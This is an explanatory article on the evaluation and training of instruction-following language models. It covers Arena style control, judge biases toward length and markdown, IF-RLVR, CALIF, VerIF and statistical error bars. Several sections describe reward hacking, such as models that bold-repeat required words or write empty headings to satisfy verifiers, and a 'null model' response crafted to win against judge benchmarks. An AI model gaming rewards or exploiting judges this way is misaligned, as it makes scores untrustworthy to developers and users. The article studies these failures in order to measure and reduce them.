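### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Presentation can sway human voters too. In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked surprisingly high on Chatbot Arena. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* looked through its contests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and noted that GPT-4o mini had a distinctive style with many lists and line breaks, and that Claude refused slightly too many requests.

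LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction called style control. The site already used a regression to turn votes into ratings, so the researchers added four features of the responses: their length and their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. If $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of models A and B, the probability that a user prefers A's response becomes

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_{s=1}^{4}\gamma_s z_s\Big),$$

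where $z_s$ measures how much more of feature $s$ A's response has, and $\gamma_s$ is the effect of that feature on votes. The ranking then uses only the strengths. To calculate $z_s$, the researchers divide the difference between the two responses by their sum and normalize the result. An extra 20 tokens therefore matters much more when the shorter response has 20 tokens (20/60, or 0.33) than when it has 500 (20/1,020, or 0.02).

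Style control, unlike AlpacaEval's length control, estimates one set of effects from the votes on all models. This makes a model that always writes long responses easier to handle, because the effect of length can be estimated from other models' results. However, the method assumes that users reward length equally whichever model produces it.

The table gives the estimated effects, depending on which features the regression included.

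| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Formatting seems to matter a fair amount in a regression that leaves out length, but adding length reduces the effect of lists by almost three quarters. Long responses tend to contain more lists, so much of the apparent preference for lists was probably a preference for long responses. With all four features included, a model with a one-unit advantage in length would get 56% of the votes against an equally strong model. Arena's top model had about the same advantage over the fifteenth-place model in November 2026.

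With style control, GPT-4o mini fell from sixth place to eleventh and Grok-2 mini from sixth to eighteenth, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth. These changes are consistent with the smaller models having gained votes through presentation, but they don't prove it because, as LMSYS points out, the analysis is observational. On a reasoning question, for example, a step-by-step explanation makes a response both longer and better, and the regression can't separate their effects on the vote.

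Refusals could cause the opposite error. A refusal is usually short and often loses because it contains no answer. The regression may attribute part of that loss to length and adjust the model's score upward despite the refusal. If this happened often, Claude's rise in the ranking would be a little too large.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji and tone to the regression. Length still had by far the largest effect, at 0.238. Tone had a smaller effect, and emoji had almost none. Before any adjustment, very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative responses did so 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues suggest that very negative responses win when users ask for harshness, as in "Roast me". In those cases, correcting for tone takes away credit for following the instruction.

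The effects of style also depend on the task. In August 2025, Arena noticed that they differed between web search and ordinary chat, and switched its search leaderboard back to uncorrected ratings by default while it studied them. The site still uses style control elsewhere, and the method is in LMArena's published ranking code.

### Same content, different formatting

Presenting the same answer in two forms can separate style from content more cleanly than a regression can. Soumik did this with five judge models between April and June 2025, using 50 questions, each with one answer written in both markdown and plain prose. Each judge compared every pair in both orders and could choose either version or a tie.

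Soumik also asked two people to choose between the versions for 30 of the questions. They picked the markdown version 57% of the time. The second column of the table compares this with the judges' choices on the same 30 pairs, and the other columns show the results of two tests of length.

| Judge | Chose markdown | Preference for longer version | Chose complete over truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
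| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | +0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | −0.04 | 96% |
| Two people | 57% | – | – |

Four of the five judges favoured markdown much more than the two people did. Llama called many of the pairs ties, which lowered its overall figure, but when it chose between the two answers, it picked markdown about 96% of the time. GPT-4o was the exception, picking markdown in 57% of its choices, the same rate as the people.

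The human comparison is small, and one of the two people was Soumik. They agreed on only 53% of the pairs, which is close to chance. The 57% is therefore an imprecise estimate of what readers in general prefer, but the low agreement also suggests that neither version was clearly easier to read. A judge that picks markdown nearly every time is probably not responding to a difference most readers would notice.

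The preference for markdown depended on the topic, too. On maths questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 always chose it. For creative writing, Claude had no overall preference and GPT-4o leaned towards prose. Formatting may well make a derivation easier to follow, so some of the preference on technical questions could be reasonable. A breakdown of the human choices by topic would help settle this, but Soumik doesn't give one.

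The first length test used 50 pairs in which the longer version added elaboration but no new facts. A score of +1 means that a judge always preferred the longer version, and −1 means that it always preferred the shorter one. Llama and both Gemini models preferred the longer versions. Claude scored −0.12, a slight preference for the shorter versions that may be little more than noise with only 50 pairs. These results contradict one of the paper's summary claims, that all the judges preferred concise responses.

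In the second test, the shorter version was a complete answer cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges usually preferred the complete answer, so even those that favoured padding could recognise missing content, or at least didn't always prefer the shorter answer. For Llama and the Gemini models, a preference for length alone would have produced much the same result. The results for Claude and GPT-4o are better evidence of judgment, since they rejected truncated answers without favouring padded ones.

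Changing the judge's instructions reduced one bias but sometimes worsened another. When Soumik asked the judges to reason step by step, Claude's preference for markdown fell from 0.68 to 0.49 on the same scale from −1 to +1, but GPT-4o's preference for longer responses rose from −0.04 to +0.26. A more elaborate procedure combined reasoning with scores on five criteria and ran each comparison in both orders. It raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5% without reducing its preference for markdown, which rose slightly from 0.68 to 0.73.

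### Equal lengths from the start

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by making the responses equally long before the judge evaluates them. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four open models summarize 200 *Guardian* science articles. Four judge models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, then compared the summaries in pairs.

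Each summary was supposed to be a tenth as long as its article, but only 60% of GPT-OSS 120B's first drafts and 7% of GLM-4.5-Air's came within 10% of that target. When the judges compared these drafts, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that produced a winner, even though winners were only about 13 or 14 words longer than losers on average.

The researchers then had a program count the words in each draft and report to the model how far it was from the target. The model rewrote each summary until the length was right, which worked for all but four of the 800. With lengths controlled, the longer summary won 57% of the time, and winners were only about one word longer on average.

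Zarei and colleagues had no human ratings of the summaries, so the drop from 74% to 57% doesn't measure bias alone. In a summary of under 100 words, 14 more words could hold another finding from the article, and a careful reader might prefer the longer version because of it. The experiment is still useful in practice, because when all models write to the same length, none can win by writing more, and the judge has to compare how each used the space. Length control by regression only estimates the result of that comparison.

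With the length difference gone, the order of the summaries had a large effect. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed between 24% and 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. The judges usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article. Soumik used pairs of identical responses, so it did not include this harder test. Letting the judges declare a tie and asking them to consider each criterion separately cut disagreements between verdicts in the two orders by 44% to 65%.

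These results suggest that length often decided comparisons that the judges could not otherwise settle. Length and formatting are therefore most likely to determine the winner when good models are closely matched.

### High scores for a response that answers nothing

Judges can also reward responses with no useful content. In 2024, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* tested a "null model", a fixed response returned for every prompt. The response had nothing to do with any of the prompts, but the researchers had crafted it to get high marks from a judge.

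The null model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 86.5%, far above the 50% that GPT-4 Turbo gets against itself. On MT-Bench it scored 9.55 out of 10, higher than the 8.99 that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, another benchmark that uses a judge model. Keeping the test prompts secret wouldn't have prevented these scores, because the researchers designed the model's text without using them.

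Length control couldn't stop the null model from winning because it removes only the part of a verdict that the regression attributes to length. If a text wins by exploiting another weakness in the judge, the regression attributes those wins to the model's strength. Adding more style features wouldn't help unless one of them captured the exploit.

A benchmark that checks responses with programs would have caught this trick, because no fixed text can be all in capitals for one IFEval prompt and all in lower case for the next. Programs miss things too, as DeepSeek's five numbers showed, but a response at least has to meet the constraint in its prompt.

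A null model's scores show that a high win rate is trustworthy only if nobody has optimized the responses against the judge, but they don't mean that ordinary models' win rates are fake. Developers can optimize against a judge without intending to cheat. When He and colleagues used a judge's verdicts as a training reward, their model learned to add claims that it had followed all the instructions.

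Ordinary judge preferences may also be a poor guide to other qualities. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared them with more concrete measures of alignment and found no correlation.

The null model led to at least one change to AlpacaEval. In *Add NullModel to AlpacaEval*, the GitHub user xszheng2020 (2024) proposed adding the model to the benchmark's public repository on behalf of the researchers at Sea AI Lab. The maintainers accepted the proposal on 23 October 2024. Developers can learn about the exploit from the entry, but it doesn't make the judge less vulnerable. It is unclear whether AlpacaEval or the other two benchmarks ever changed their scoring in response.

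## What the scores show when post-training methods are compared

Developers often use benchmark scores to choose between two training methods, and which method scores higher can depend on the benchmark. Pyatkin and colleagues tested four versions of Tülu 3 8B on IFEval, IFBench, AlpacaEval and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The last version went through IF-RLVR, reinforcement learning that rewards a model for meeting the constraints in a prompt.

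| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 | 76.2 |
| SFT, DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
| SFT, DPO, general RLVR (the released model) | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 |
| SFT, DPO, IF-RLVR | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |

DPO improved on SFT by every measure in the table, so a developer could have used any of them to choose between the two. IF-RLVR raised the DPO version's IFEval score by 11.1 points and its IFBench score by 19.1 points, but lowered its AlpacaEval win rate by 12.2 points. The choice between the DPO and IF-RLVR versions therefore depends on whether the developer looks at the constraint benchmarks or at AlpacaEval.

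Pyatkin and colleagues write that IF-RLVR "slightly harms" some other results. That fits GSM8K, where the score fell by about a point, but the model lost more than a third of its AlpacaEval win rate. Shorter responses may explain part of that loss, since AlpacaEval's judge tends to favour long ones. But GPT-4.1 also rated the DPO version's responses higher when it judged only how well they answered the request.

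The same researchers applied IF-RLVR to a Qwen2.5 7B model that had only been pretrained. It scored 53.7 on IFBench, well above every version of Tülu in the table, but only 1.1 on AlpacaEval. The low AlpacaEval score is unsurprising for a model without SFT or DPO, but someone who saw only the IFBench score would not know the model was a poor assistant.

Which training method scores higher can depend on whether the same constraints appear in a single message or later in a conversation. After training on single messages, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 89.1 on IFEval's constraints in single messages and 85.2 when they appeared later in a conversation. After training on conversations, it scored 81.5 and 90.2, respectively.

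### How IF-RLVR rewards a response

The training prompts combine ordinary requests with one or more constraints, and a verifier checks each constraint. For a prompt $x$ with $n$ constraints, response $r$ earns

$$R(x,r)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i(x,r)\,m_i\,w_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the verdict on constraint $i$, and the multiplier $m_i$ and weight $w_i$ let developers make some constraints count for more. If both are always 1, a response that meets two of three constraints earns 2. Nothing in the sum depends on whether the response answers the request.

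The group relative policy optimization (GRPO) algorithm uses these rewards to update the model. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. If four responses earn 3, 2, 2 and 1, the average is 2, so training makes the first response more likely and the last one less likely. GRPO treats a full explanation and an empty one the same if they earn the same reward. Empty responses also satisfy some constraints more easily. For example, a very short response has fewer chances to break a rule against repeating any word more than five times.

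Other constraints lead to long, empty responses. One of Pyatkin and colleagues' training prompts asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise its daily profit. The response must have at least 972 words and six highlighted sections, and include five particular words, one of them at least five times. An over-trained model just repeated the five words in bold. With enough repetition, this satisfies every constraint without mentioning a price. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing better at what the reward is meant to measure.

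### DPO and GRPO on the same prompts

The first table can't show whether reinforcement learning teaches constraints better than DPO does, because Tülu's DPO stage used general preference data. Pyatkin and colleagues therefore ran a closer comparison. They collected responses from five models and used verifiers to pair responses that met every constraint with responses that broke at least one. They trained the same models on the same 31,751 prompts, using either DPO with these pairs or GRPO with verifier rewards.

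| Starting model | Further training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT version | None | 72.8 | 20.7 |
| SFT version | DPO | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| SFT version | GRPO | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| DPO version | None | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| DPO version | DPO | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| DPO version | GRPO | 89.7 | 30.6 |

GRPO led by nine or ten points on IFEval, whose constraint types the training covered. On IFBench's new constraint types, it led by only 3.4 points when training started from the SFT version and 1.3 points, or about four of the 300 prompts, when it started from the DPO version.

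The two methods also used different training data. GRPO learned from the model's own responses, while DPO learned from those of five other models, which may have been less suitable. *IFDECORATOR* reports another comparison that favours reinforcement learning. Its full method raised Qwen2.5 7B's IFEval score from 72.6% to 83.7%, whereas DPO on the same kind of data lowered it to 71.5%. The researchers attribute DPO's result to wasted data, because DPO needs a passing and a failing response to the same prompt, and only 20% of prompts supplied both, even after 64 attempts per prompt.

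The amount and choice of data may matter more than the algorithm. Like the GRPO run in the matched comparison, the IF-RLVR model in the first table started from the DPO version and used GRPO, but it scored 44.6 on IFBench, 14 points higher. Most of the IF-RLVR experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. The matched runs used fewer, and only prompts that at least one of the five models had fully complied with. This restriction was necessary to build the pairs for DPO, but it may have excluded harder prompts that would have been useful for GRPO.

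The apparent winner can also depend on whether researchers compare gains or final scores. GRPO added 13.0 IFEval points to the SFT version and 8.6 to the DPO version, but the run that started from the DPO version finished with the higher score. *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's report on a later family of open models, describes training with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, and reports that reinforcement learning helped more after DPO than directly after SFT.

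### Does the reward cause the loss of quality?

Yoon and colleagues compared three published OLMo 3 DPO models with the RLVR models made from them. In all three pairs, the RLVR version met more of IFBench's constraints, but judge models rated its answers to the requests lower. This fits the pattern in Tülu, but OLMo 3's reinforcement learning also covered other tasks, so the constraint rewards may not have caused all of the decline in answer quality.

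In one experiment, IF-RLVR raised average constraint satisfaction on IFBench from 26.98% to 44.93% but lowered average response quality from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Quality fell in all five settings tested, which were Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 4B, each with and without reasoning, and the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B.

Only part of the loss in quality can be due to constraints that would make any answer worse. On prompts where the model met the constraints both before and after training, quality fell by an average of 1.26 points, so better answers were possible under the same constraints. On prompts where the model met them only after training, quality fell by 2.05 points, and some of that loss may have been unavoidable.

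In one example, a model had to define preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, using "!?!?" in place of bullet points. Before IF-RLVR, it defined all four but omitted the marker. Afterward, it wrote only the marker and the name of each form. This response satisfied the verifier but received a quality rating of 1.

Goldstein and colleagues observed the change while training Qwen2.5 7B on IFTrain, the training set that Pyatkin and colleagues published with IFBench. By step 180 the reward had reached its maximum, and a developer monitoring only the reward would have seen no problem. But the median response to a separate set of prompts had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390 it was down to 18 words, and some training responses consisted of empty section headings or one phrase repeated many times.

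### Rewarding the answer as well as the constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to correct the problem by combining the verifiers with a general reward model. If $V$ is the verifier reward and $S$ is the reward model's score, the combined reward is

$$F=\begin{cases}V+1 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S>7,\\ V-0.5 & \text{if } V>0 \text{ and } S\le 7,\\ V & \text{if } V\le 0.\end{cases}$$

They chose 7 because it was close to the reward model's average score. A good answer that meets two constraints now gets a reward of 3, while a poor answer that meets three gets 2.5. An answer that meets no constraints still gets 0, however good it is.

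With this reward, the AlpacaEval win rate recovered from 21.3 to 31.6, close to the 33.5 it had before IF-RLVR. IFEval fell to 86.1 and IFBench to 30. The model lost 14.6 of the 19.1 points it had gained on IFBench, though the paper calls the result "slightly lower on instruction following". A developer who cares about unfamiliar constraints might not accept this trade. The new reward may not explain the whole difference, because the run may also have differed in length from the earlier one.

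### CALIF

Yoon and colleagues propose a method called CALIF that needs neither a reward model nor a judge. It relies on the idea that a real answer should look plausible as a response to the request alone. A language model can measure this, because it assigns a probability to every token it reads. For a response of $T$ tokens $r_1,\dots,r_T$, the average log-likelihood under the starting model $\pi$ is

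$$\ell(r)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(r_t\mid \text{request},\,r_1,\dots,r_{t-1}).$$

A bare list of musical terms is an unlikely response to a request for definitions, so its $\ell$ should be low. The method works as follows:

1. Before training, the starting model responds to the full prompt, constraints included. The likelihood of that response given only the request is the lower bound, $\ell_0$.
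2. The starting model also responds to the request without constraints. The likelihood of that response is the upper bound, $\ell_1$.
3. During training, verifiers calculate the share of constraints each new response meets, $V$, and the starting model calculates its likelihood, $\ell$.
4. If $\ell$ is below $\ell_0$, the response earns $V$. If $\ell$ is between the bounds and $V$ is above zero, it earns a bonus of 0.1 on top of $V$. If $\ell$ is above $\ell_1$, it earns nothing.

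Suppose the bounds are −1.5 and −0.9, and three responses meet every constraint. One with a likelihood of −5 earns 1, one at −1.2 earns 1.1, and one at −0.5 earns 0. The bonus is small, but GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so when several meet all the constraints, the bonus can determine which one training reinforces. Occasionally the lower bound exceeds the upper one. Then no response gets the bonus, and those above $\ell_1$ still earn nothing.

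The upper bound is necessary because predictable text isn't always good. When the researchers rewarded likelihood directly, Qwen3 1.7B learned to repeat itself. Its average response grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and its quality rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Removing only CALIF's upper bound gave a rating of 3.51, and removing only the lower bound gave 2.16.

The table shows averages over the five settings.

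| | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Rubric results better than the starting model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | 26.98% | 4.51 | – |
| IF-RLVR | 44.93% | 2.96 | 14 of 45 |
| CALIF | 34.64% | 4.59 | 40 of 45 |

CALIF preserved quality but achieved only 43% of IF-RLVR's gain in constraint satisfaction. On IFBench alone, it would look like the weaker method.

The rubric results come from AdvancedIF's single-message prompts, FollowBench and ComplexBench, with nine measures in total for each of the five settings. For Tülu, the share of AdvancedIF responses that met every criterion rose from 27.7% to 32.9% with CALIF and to 28.4% with IF-RLVR. On FollowBench, the share that met every constraint rose from 65.3% to 67.9% with CALIF but fell to 58.9% with IF-RLVR. CALIF did better than IF-RLVR in 41 of the 45 comparisons. The four exceptions were all on ComplexBench's format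 constraints, which most closely match the constraints used in training.

These 45 comparisons provide less evidence than their number suggests, since three of the nine rubric measures come from the same FollowBench responses. The results also depend heavily on which setting is tested. IF-RLVR improved six of the nine measures for Qwen3 4B with reasoning but worsened all nine for Qwen3 1.7B without reasoning. Nine of its 14 improvements came from the two settings with reasoning.

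A simpler way to limit the damage is to penalise the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. When Yoon and colleagues made this penalty strong enough to return Qwen3 1.7B's quality rating to its original 3.98, constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22% to 23.00%. CALIF reached 28.78% with a quality rating of 4.01.

The researchers also tried giving the bonus to responses that a judge model rated highly, with either the starting model or a larger Qwen model as the judge. CALIF beat both versions on 10 of 11 measures for Tülu and 7 of 11 for Qwen3 4B with reasoning. Rewards from the judges produced higher response quality in three of the four runs. That advantage may be partly artificial, because they used the same rating instructions for the reward and the evaluation.

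### Adding a judge to the verifier

In CALIF, likelihood stands in for quality. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, instead used a judge to check constraints that programs can't. Code checks length, format and keywords, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, checks constraints on style and content. If $h$ is 1 when the response passes all the code checks and $s$ is 1 when the judge says it meets all the other constraints, the reward is

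$$R=\frac{h+s}{2}.$$

After further training on about 22,000 prompts with an average of 6.2 constraints each, the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B raised its strict prompt-level score on IFEval from 68.4 to 84.5. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 7.9 to 22.0.

VerIF's gain on AlpacaEval and IF-RLVR's loss are hard to compare because the two methods started from different versions of Tülu. VerIF started from the SFT version, which had a very low score and plenty of room to improve, while IF-RLVR started from the DPO version. Their final scores were close, at 22.0 for VerIF and 21.3 for IF-RLVR. When Peng and colleagues used VerIF to train a small Qwen model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, its AlpacaEval score fell from 16.6 to 15.5. The evidence that VerIF avoids the trade-off is therefore mixed, and a run from Tülu's DPO version would test it better.

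Peng and colleagues' own variants are easier to interpret because they all started from the SFT version of Tülu. CFBench, in the last column, includes many constraints that only a judge can check.

| Reward | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 68.4 | 63 |
| Code and QwQ-32B | 84.5 | 72 |
| QwQ-32B checks everything | 81.7 | 70 |
| Code only | 74.7 | 59 |
| Code and Qwen2.5-72B | 76.9 | 71 |

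Training with only code checks as the reward raised the IFEval score but left the CFBench score below its starting point. About 78% of the constraints in the training prompts needed a judge, so the code-only reward ignored most constraints. It might have done better if code could have checked most of them. Replacing the judge, QwQ-32B, with a larger model that didn't reason first lowered the IFEval score by 7.6 points, even though IFEval uses no judge.

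A judge also slows training. Judging with QwQ-32B took about 80% of the time for each training step. Peng and colleagues trained a 7B replacement judge that needs one GPU instead of eight, and the model trained with it scored 80.0 on IFEval.

*IFDECORATOR* rewards a response only if it passes every check, including a judge's check that it fulfils the user's intent, which is stricter than averaging the results. When the researchers removed the intent check, the model's IFEval score rose to 90.0%, above all their finished models, but it also took many more shortcuts. When programs alone determined the reward, Qwen2.5 7B at one point took shortcuts on 66% of the paper's trip-wire prompts.

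### When the test's verifier is also the reward

The most convenient verifiers for training are often those already built for a benchmark. *AM-Thinking-v1* (Ji, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32B reasoning model from the Chinese property company Beike. For its instruction-following prompts, the team used IFEval's own program in strict mode to compute the reward. A response received 1 if it passed every check and 0 otherwise.

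The AM-Thinking-v1 team removed training prompts that resembled test prompts, which prevents the model from memorising the test. The model could still practise IFEval's constraint types and learn the checking program's exact interpretation of them, including its mistakes. For example, one faulty verifier accepts only exactly five sections when the prompt asks for at least five. Training with it would teach a model to write the minimum, which would raise its score without making its responses more useful. AM-Thinking-v1's headline results cover maths, coding and chat, so there is no reason to think the team wanted to inflate an IFEval score. But anyone comparing the model with others on IFEval would need to know how the team trained it.

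Goldstein and colleagues did the same with their document-writing benchmark, LIFT-Bench. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on either IFTrain or LIFT-Train, which uses LIFT-Bench's scoring rule as its reward.

| Benchmark | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
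| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Each training set did best on the benchmarks it resembles. LIFT-Train raised the LIFT-Bench score by 39.9 points but no other score by more than 1.1. The model clearly got better at writing documents from outlines, but it may also have learned the preferences of the judge, which was the same in training and testing. The researchers cite lower scores on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench as evidence that IFTrain leads to more reward hacking. Those drops are small, and much better evidence is that responses got shorter after training on IFTrain. A version of LIFT-Train without outlines, whose prompts look more like IFTrain's, didn't cause the same shortening.

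A developer can also fit a model to a test without using the test as a reward. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that Ai2 evaluated the 8B model every 100 training steps and released the checkpoint with the best overall performance on MATH and IFEval. Some of the best-scoring checkpoint's lead will usually be luck. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of one point, the best would look about 1.5 points better than it was. Choosing the checkpoint with one set of prompts and reporting its score on another removes this bias.

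*IFDECORATOR* takes a similar precaution when testing for reward hacking. Its trip-wire prompts don't affect the reward, so the model can't learn to avoid those traps while still taking shortcuts elsewhere.

### How large a difference needs to be

A benchmark's prompts are a small sample of the prompts it could have contained, and a different sample would give different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to calculate the resulting uncertainty. If a model passes a share $p$ of $n$ prompts, the standard error of its score is

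$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a model that passes 80% of IFEval's 541 prompts, this is 1.7 percentage points. If we treat the scores of two such models as independent, the standard error of the difference between them is

$$\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2}\approx\sqrt{1.72^2+1.72^2}\approx 2.4.$$

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 4.8 points. Two equally good models could therefore differ by up to about five points by chance, so a three-point lead alone doesn't show that one model is better.

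The scores aren't really independent, though, because both models answer the same prompts and tend to find the same ones difficult. A paired analysis uses this by looking only at prompts where the verdicts differ. Suppose model A passes 50 prompts that model B fails, and B passes 30 that A fails. A leads by 20 prompts, or 3.7 points. With $b=50$ and $c=30$, the standard error of the lead is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n}-\left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]}\approx 1.6\text{ points}.$$

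The margin is now 3.2 points, so a lead of 3.7 is unlikely to be chance, although it would have been inconclusive had we treated the scores as independent. This calculation needs the verdict on every prompt, which researchers seldom publish with their averages.

IF-RLVR's gains of 11.1 points on IFEval and 19.1 on IFBench are far too large to be sampling error. GRPO's 1.3-point lead over DPO on IFBench could count as evidence that GRPO is better only if the two models had given the same result on nearly every prompt. In Goldstein and colleagues' experiment, IFTrain lowered the AdvancedIF score by 1.8 points, but without a paired analysis, the margin of error for that benchmark is more than three points.

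Researchers can reduce the error further by running each prompt several times and averaging the results. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of passing a prompt is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Running each prompt twice then reduces the variance by a third, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that combining paired analysis with averaging allows controlled experiments to detect differences several times smaller.

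Miller also warns against treating related prompts as independent. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, grouping the questions by passage when calculating the standard error made it three times as large. The same correction would apply to the series in FollowBench and the groups of ten prompts in IFEval++.

None of these calculations accounts for random variation between training runs. Yoon and colleagues evaluated each model three times, which shows how much its responses vary but not how much its scores would change if they retrained it with a different random seed. If two methods have similar scores, researchers need several training runs of each to know which is better.

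### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To compare DPO with IF-RLVR, a researcher would start both from the same checkpoint and report that checkpoint's scores alongside the final ones. Both methods would train on the same prompts and the same types of constraint, and the types used in the test would appear in both training sets or in neither. Even with the same number of prompts, the methods can use different amounts of computation, since GRPO generates new responses throughout training while DPO can reuse a fixed set. A method that scores higher with far more computation may still be the right choice, but the comparison should report how much each method used.

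The models also need the same decoding settings, such as the response length limit and the temperature, which controls how random the responses are. Lowering the temperature to get steadier scores is a bad idea, because it changes the model's behaviour and, as Miller shows, can even increase the error from the choice of prompts.

Differences in reasoning are easy to overlook when comparing post-training methods. Pyatkin and colleagues found that IF-RLVR took the pretrained Qwen2.5 7B to 53.7 on IFBench and the instruct version to 45.9. The instruct version's earlier post-training might explain the gap, but so might reasoning. The pretrained model learned to reason before answering and could use up to 10,240 tokens, while the usual limit in their experiments was 2,048. To find out which difference mattered, they would have to train both models with and without reasoning.

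The judge, its instructions and the baseline it compares responses with also have to stay the same. Pyatkin and colleagues give Tülu's SFT version an AlpacaEval score of 12.4 and the released model 34.5, a gap of 22 points. Peng and colleagues give the same two models 7.9 and 39.9, a gap of 32. A new method's score from one of these papers can't be compared with an old method's score from the other, so a researcher comparing the methods has to run both models again.
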